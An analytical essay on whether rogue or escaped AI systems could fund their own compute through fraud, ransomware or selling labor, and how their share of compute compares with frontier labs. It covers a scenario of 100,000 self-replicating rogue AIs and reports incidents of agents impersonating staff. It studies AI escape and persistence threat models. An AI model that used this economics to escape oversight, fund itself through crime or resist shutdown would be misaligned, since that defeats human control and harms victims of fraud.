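Most of that growth seems to have come from larger payments. The average payment rose from $782 to $2,764, a 253% increase according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Dividing $14 billion by $2,764 gives about 5 million payments. The same calculation for 2024 gives more than 12 million, even with the lower first estimate of that year's income, so scammers earned more from fewer payments. Dividing ransomware income by S-RM's average ransom gives only a few thousand payments.

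### Selling AI labor

A rogue AI could also do ordinary work for pay. The strongest argument for this source of income is that legitimate AI companies leave some demand unmet. Some customers want services these companies refuse to provide, such as help with cybercrime. Others may want cheaper labor. A lab has to recover the cost of developing its models and faces limited competition, so it can charge well above the cost of inference. An escaped model has no development costs to recover and could charge less.

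Another part of the argument is harder to test. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developer's, might work less well for a company than for itself. An escaped copy could then be more productive than the same model working for its developer.

Running a model the size of Claude Fable 5 on rented chips costs an estimated $5.40 to $10.80 per agent-hour, while Anthropic charges about $50. An escaped model that sold its labor for $25 an hour would keep $14 to $20 of that after paying for its compute, so 120 to 160 agents with constant work could net $20 million a year.

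For the fourth premise, this income differs from ransoms because each new agent would bring in money as long as customers had work for it, while more compute doesn't make ransomware victims more likely to pay. Every dollar spent on compute would return between $2.30 and $4.60 in sales, so the actor could keep using the proceeds to rent more chips and sell more labor.

The main limit is finding customers. Many businesses want to know who will handle their data and who is responsible if the work goes wrong. The developer of the stolen model would also have a strong reason to look for unauthorized sellers. The market for cybercrime services already has suppliers, including underground marketplaces that, according to Axios, sell AI hacking services and versions of leading models with their safeguards removed.

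The price advantage may not last long either. The best open-weight models are about four months behind frontier models, and an efficient one costs around 17 cents per agent-hour to run. Once such a model can do the same job, an escaped frontier model can no longer charge $25. An actor that started with an open-weight model would have no special advantage.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue shows that demand for AI labor is large enough to fund a lab. But the rogue actor would already need to be about the size of a frontier lab to earn as much as one spends. To clear $40 billion at $25 an hour, it would have to keep 230,000 to 320,000 frontier agents in paid work, using roughly 0.5 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million at the end of 2025.

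### Whether one actor could capture tens of billions

Only fraud against individuals and the sale of AI labor are large enough to provide tens of billions of dollars a year. Cryptocurrency scams alone take in $14–17 billion, but no single actor receives all of it.

The share that one actor can take varies between markets. Qilin had 13% of ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026, and LockBit had 20–30% before its takedown. Cryptocurrency theft is much more concentrated. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that the country took about $2 billion in 2025, roughly 59% of the total. That is more than twice what all ransomware gangs combined received.

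North Korea is a government, so it falls outside the definition of a rogue actor, and it can protect its hackers from arrest at home. It is also easier for one actor to take a large share of theft than of fraud, because a few large break-ins can account for much of a year's total. An actor that took 59% of the income from cryptocurrency scams would receive about $10 billion, but it would have to collect millions of separate payments.

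An AI with thousands of copies could manage that many conversations in many languages. But its rivals could too, because open-weight models are available to everyone. When stolen logins and AI-assisted tools made network access plentiful, sellers competed and its price fell by 69%. Cheap AI fraud could similarly increase criminals' total income while leaving each of them with a modest share. An actor with a much better model than anyone else's would face less competition while that lead lasted.

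To take in $40 billion, one actor would need a fifth of what GovAI estimates criminals take from individuals. If it lost the same share of its income before buying compute as in the middle case for ransomware, it would need almost half, about $93 billion, to have $40 billion left. That is more than all the cryptocurrency laundered in 2025, which Bloomberg Government puts at just over $82 billion. An operation of that size would also attract far more attention than LockBit, which police disrupted when it was taking around $107 million a year.

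The required growth rates are just as hard to reach. Suppose an actor starts with all $820 million of ransomware income and tries to match Anthropic's compute spending within three years. If that spending keeps growing fourfold annually, the actor's income must grow almost 15-fold every year. Even if Anthropic's spending stopped growing, the income would have to grow 3.6-fold a year. By comparison, cryptocurrency scams grew about 1.4-fold in 2025.

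The fourth premise therefore holds for an actor that wants to keep pace with a frontier lab, unless it can sell AI labor on a lab's scale. The premise is much weaker for the test budgets. An AI that does every job in a ransomware operation needs to collect about $268 million in ransoms to keep $200 million, roughly twice what today's leading groups collect. If fraud cost the AI no more to run than ransomware, it could keep the same amount by taking less than 2% of what cryptocurrency scammers took in 2025.

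## Whether a small share of the world's compute still matters

Even an AI that kept $200 million a year could rent only about 0.5% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Under the fifth premise of the niche-player argument, that percentage determines how much the actor matters. The premise makes sense if the actor has to beat a frontier lab at something. It makes less sense for abilities with a fixed cost, because the actor may become able to afford them even while its share of compute shrinks.

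### How fast the share shrinks

An actor's share of a frontier lab's compute changes as follows:

share after t years = starting share × (actor's growth / frontier's growth)^t

Both growth rates are yearly factors, so 4 means fourfold growth. The $820 million budget would rent 2.2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If the actor's compute stays the same while OpenAI's keeps growing fourfold a year, the share falls to 0.14% in two years:

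2.2% × (1 / 4)² = 0.14%

An actor with a flat income might do somewhat better than this. Its compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year if sellers passed on the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, though they didn't in early 2026.

The table gives the share after two years for other growth rates, again starting from 2.2%.

| Actor's compute each year | Frontier grows 4-fold | Frontier grows 2.5-fold | Frontier grows 1.5-fold | Frontier stops growing |
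|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.14% | 0.35% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Grows 1.5-fold (flat income, better chips) | 0.31% | 0.79% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| Grows 3-fold (income doubles, better chips) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 20% |

Against fourfold growth, an actor would have to increase its income about 2.7-fold each year just to hold its share.

Epoch AI doubts that fourfold annual growth can last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so for now they can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger part of its output. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

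Chip production would then have to speed up, and money would become the obstacle. Capital spending on AI is approaching 1% of the world's economic output and already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies building the most. If chips keep improving at the current rate, fourfold annual growth would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

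OpenAI's internal forecast is that its data centers will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, modestly slower than the threefold a year before that.

A slowdown would probably come too late to preserve much of the actor's share. After five years of fourfold growth in the labs' compute, the share of an actor with a flat income and steadily better chips would have fallen to 0.016%. The labs' compute would also keep growing after that, since they would add new chips every year even if their spending stayed flat.

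### When an old frontier model becomes affordable

The share formula leaves out the fact that any given level of AI ability gets cheaper. If reaching it costs C today and the cost falls k-fold a year, the cost after t years is C / k^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C / B) / ln k

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a model that costs $1 billion to train today and a budget of $20 million, C / B is 50. The wait is 3.9 / 1.1, or 3.6 years, if k is 3, and 3.9 / 2.3, or 1.7 years, if k is 10.

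| Yearly budget | Wait if k is 3 | Wait if k is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $200 million | 1.5 years | 8 months |
| $820 million | 2 months | 1 month |

Halving the budget adds only about eight months to the wait when k is 3 and less than four months when k is 10. Experiments have a larger effect. If they bring the total cost to ten times that of the final run, the wait grows by 2.1 years when k is 3 and by one year when k is 10.

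By then the frontier will have moved on, and each new generation costs more to begin with. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A model that a lab trains one year later therefore becomes affordable to the actor

1 + ln 3.5 / ln k

years later, which is 2.1 years if k is 3 and 1.5 years if k is 10. So the actor passes through the same generations of models at about half the frontier's speed in the first case and about two-thirds in the second. It falls further behind every year, and its models still keep getting better.

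That is enough to worry people concerned about particular dangerous abilities. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that if progress were fast and easily copied, then soon after frontier models could help novices develop biological weapons, those novices would be able to afford to train such models themselves.

### Estimates of k

Several estimates put k between about 3 and 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei guessed about 4, and Gundlach and colleagues found about 3 among open models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5.

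These figures cover better software and data, and cheaper chips reduce the cost further. Multiplying the yearly factor of 3 for software and data by 1.49 for chips gives 4.5, which would cut the wait for the $20 million budget from 3.6 years to 2.6.

Ho's best guess is higher, about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Ho considers the evidence poor and reports a critic's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier papers found.

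For a rogue actor, the most relevant estimate is how quickly followers can reproduce an existing ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures this separately from how quickly the leaders improve. For each of a series of benchmark scores, it tracks how fast the least training compute needed to reach that score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

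Readers objected that the rates for individual scores ran from about 2 to almost 30,000, which is a bad sign for the method. One critic attributed this spread to two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, but removing them left the median at 16. It is harder to answer the objections that newer models may owe part of their scores to tuning for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computing when someone uses them. A rogue actor has to rent chips for that computing too, so a larger inference bill would offset some of the apparent saving.

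The estimates may also be too high for an actor whose compute isn't growing. Ho describes experiments in which a modern type of model was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this is typical, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from using a few ideas at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. An actor stuck at $20 million a year would benefit from those ideas once and then have to wait for new ones. The experiments imply a k of 2.23, which would lengthen its wait to 4.9 years.

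But that estimate extrapolates from small experiments to models 100,000 times larger, and it leaves out improvements in training data. Followers gain the most from better data because they can train on stronger models' outputs. In an early example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is only six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If falling costs alone had closed a tenfold gap in that time, k would be about 70. The comparison favors followers, because a company's total compute spending is a poor guide to what one model cost. Still, it suggests that a k of 10 is more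 realistic than 3 for anyone who can learn from the leaders.

A rogue actor can usually avoid the wait by using models that other developers publish. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

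The price of inference, which the actor would still have to pay, has fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimates that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, depending on the level.

### The compute penalty

People who doubt that escaped AI systems are a serious threat emphasize how little compute such systems would have. They argue that an escaped system would have to hide from people trying to shut it down while improving as fast as the labs do, with a tiny fraction of their chips. If it grew enough to spend large sums, it would attract the police. Companies would also be deliberately running millions of other AI systems, some of them perhaps misaligned too and doing far more sensitive work. On this view, a system that could survive this pressure would need to be much smarter than people, and self-replication would then be only one of many problems.

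A related argument is that a rogue AI's income depends on how capable its competitors are. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, rates Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the strongest open model once its files are public, though at least four months behind the closed frontier and probably six. Hosting a model that large is expensive and technically difficult. A rogue AI would have to bid for the hardware against companies, governments and other criminals, many of whom can use something better than Kimi K3. An AI with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could probably have made its owner rich in 2011, when nothing else came close, but it could hardly earn anything today.

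If this is right, the actor's position relative to its rivals determines its income as well as its influence. The actor needs money to rent chips, and it earns money only by being better or cheaper than its rivals.

The argument works well for an AI that sells its labor, because customers can choose another supplier, but less well for extortion. A company cannot choose which attacker steals its files, though it may have defenders with better models.

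Agents also need little money to keep running. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro costs roughly $1,500 a year, so one ransom at S-RM's average would pay for about 200 of them for a year. Rivals would have to push earnings very low before the agents could no longer cover that cost, and if inference prices fell further, the agents could survive on even less.

Others accept the compute penalty and still think rogue systems would matter. They expect such systems could not match a well-funded company, and that the world could shut them out of most of the chip supply. But removing every copy might be very difficult. Police have rarely eliminated a hacker network, even with a lot of effort, and AI systems of roughly human ability might prove as persistent. The first side answers that a larger population is easier to find. That seems right, but being easier to find would limit the population's size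 more than its chance of survival.

Both sides expect the labs to stay far ahead if they keep going at full speed. They disagree mainly about what happens if the labs slow down.

### A scenario with 100,000 rogue AIs

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario in which rogue AIs cause trouble despite staying behind the frontier. The first AI able to replicate itself without human control appears in early 2026. The first wave of rogue AIs begins about six months later, after a developer publishes the files of a capable model. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

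The scenario divides the November population by purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare, with resources from governments | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destructive goals | 3% | 3,000 |

Most of the rogue AIs that earn money still send their profits to the people who launched them. None has enough compute to improve itself much beyond some extra training and better supporting software, so in the scenario rogue AIs cannot keep pace with the labs.

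If each instance is one agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro nonstop, the first population of 100,000 instances needs about 6,700 H100-equivalents, or about 0.01% of the world's AI chips. It costs about $150 million a year, which is within the $200 million test budget.

The later figure is much harder to believe. By early 2027 in the scenario, a stolen frontier model called Agent-2 has replaced most of the earlier rogue AIs. If Agent-2 needs as much hardware as Claude Fable 5, a million copies would take two to four million H100-equivalents and cost $47–95 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized compute bill. The author concedes in a reply to a reader that Agent-2 is too large for the population to exceed a few million, but the limit is probably far lower for AIs that fund themselves through crime, given this cost. A million agents on the cheaper open-weight model would cost about $1.5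 billion, still more than all the ransoms Chainalysis traced in 2025.

No population of self-funding AI systems on this scale was known as of early December 2026. Researchers have so far seen smaller, more contained cases. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* lists an experiment by the University of Toronto and other institutions in which an AI-driven worm copied itself across a closed test network of 33 machines. Epoch AI's *Publications* include a report on three events in October 2026, when agents in another organization's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but reached no private data. Neither case involved an AI that had to earn money for its own compute.

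Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos also found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence against a wave of rogue AIs, since they might attack companies, do lawful work or go unnoticed. But capable open-weight models are already public, so the scenario's trigger has arguably occurred without the expected wave. Current models may be too unreliable to run a business alone for months, or few people may have tried to set them up to do so.

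### Damage that needs little compute

The fifth premise is weakest for harm with a low fixed cost, such as Puri's simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns. The scenario's 3,000 destructive agents would cost about $4.5 million a year to run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, less than a quarter of the smallest test budget.

Relative compute can still matter for defense. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in the Firefox test, GLM 5.3 worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders had found the flaws first, and users were exposed only because the update took time to reach them. More compute at a frontier lab protects those users only if it helps someone ship the update sooner.

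The better-equipped side has an advantage in finding new software flaws. A lab with the strongest model and millions of chips can search important software before a rogue actor does, though this helps only if someone then fixes the flaws it finds. A small share of compute therefore limits an attacker more in finding new flaws than in exploiting known ones.

### A pause at the frontier

If governments or the labs stopped frontier development, the actor's share would start to rise, but slowly. If OpenAI's compute had stayed at its end-of-2025 level, an actor with $820 million a year and steadily better chips would need more than nine years to match it, and an actor with $20 million a year would need almost nineteen.

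The actor could match the paused labs' models much sooner than their compute. With the frontier fixed at a $1 billion model, the waits of 1.7 and 3.6 years for the smallest budget would be enough for the actor to catch up with the labs' models.

A pause would probably lengthen those waits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that software progress depends on compute for experiments. The central result of its model is that if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks AI can complete. If progress in reducing the cost of a fixed ability also halved, a k of 10 would fall to about 3.2 and a k of 3 to about 1.7, and the waits would double to 3.4 and 7.1 years. The paper's assumption is contestable, as its authors acknowledge, because it rules out AI systems that speed up software research without more compute.

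Which developers a pause covers matters more than a rogue actor's budget. If developers of open-weight models kept releasing new ones, the actor would get each one for free and could overtake the paused labs without training anything. If those developers also paused, the actor would have to pay for its own research, and most criminal incomes would cover little of it.

Skeptics argue that a world able to enforce such a pause could also cut off rogue AIs. Their opponents reply that labs are easier to find and regulate because they have employees, offices and huge data centers. Which argument holds depends on what the rogue AIs are doing. A limit on large clusters would probably catch an actor that needed about 5,100 connected chips for a three-month training run, but it would do little about a few agents running on sixteen chips. Rogue systems could therefore survive a pause more easily than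 they could use it to catch up, but their presence might still make the labs and governments less willing to keep the pause going.

### A state sponsor

A government could give a rogue actor more compute than any gang could buy. A tenth of Huawei's data center in Horinger would supply about 10,500 H100-equivalents, more than a gang could rent at market prices with the $200 million budget. The actor would not have to pay launderers or a premium for secrecy, and the local police would not interfere with the site.

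Sponsorship improves the actor's position relative to the frontier much less. All of Horinger would equal about 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and 1.5% a year later if OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2026. Only a government willing to give the actor a large part of its country's AI capacity could close that gap, and it would have to take the chips from its own companies.

Sponsored systems also fit the definition of a rogue actor poorly, since they don't have to fund themselves. The scenario's cyberwarfare agents are a mixed case because they start with state resources but earn part of their own upkeep. They take risks that human operators would avoid, and the government can deny any connection with them. The government can switch them off as long as they depend on its data centers. They would need their own income to keep running without its support.
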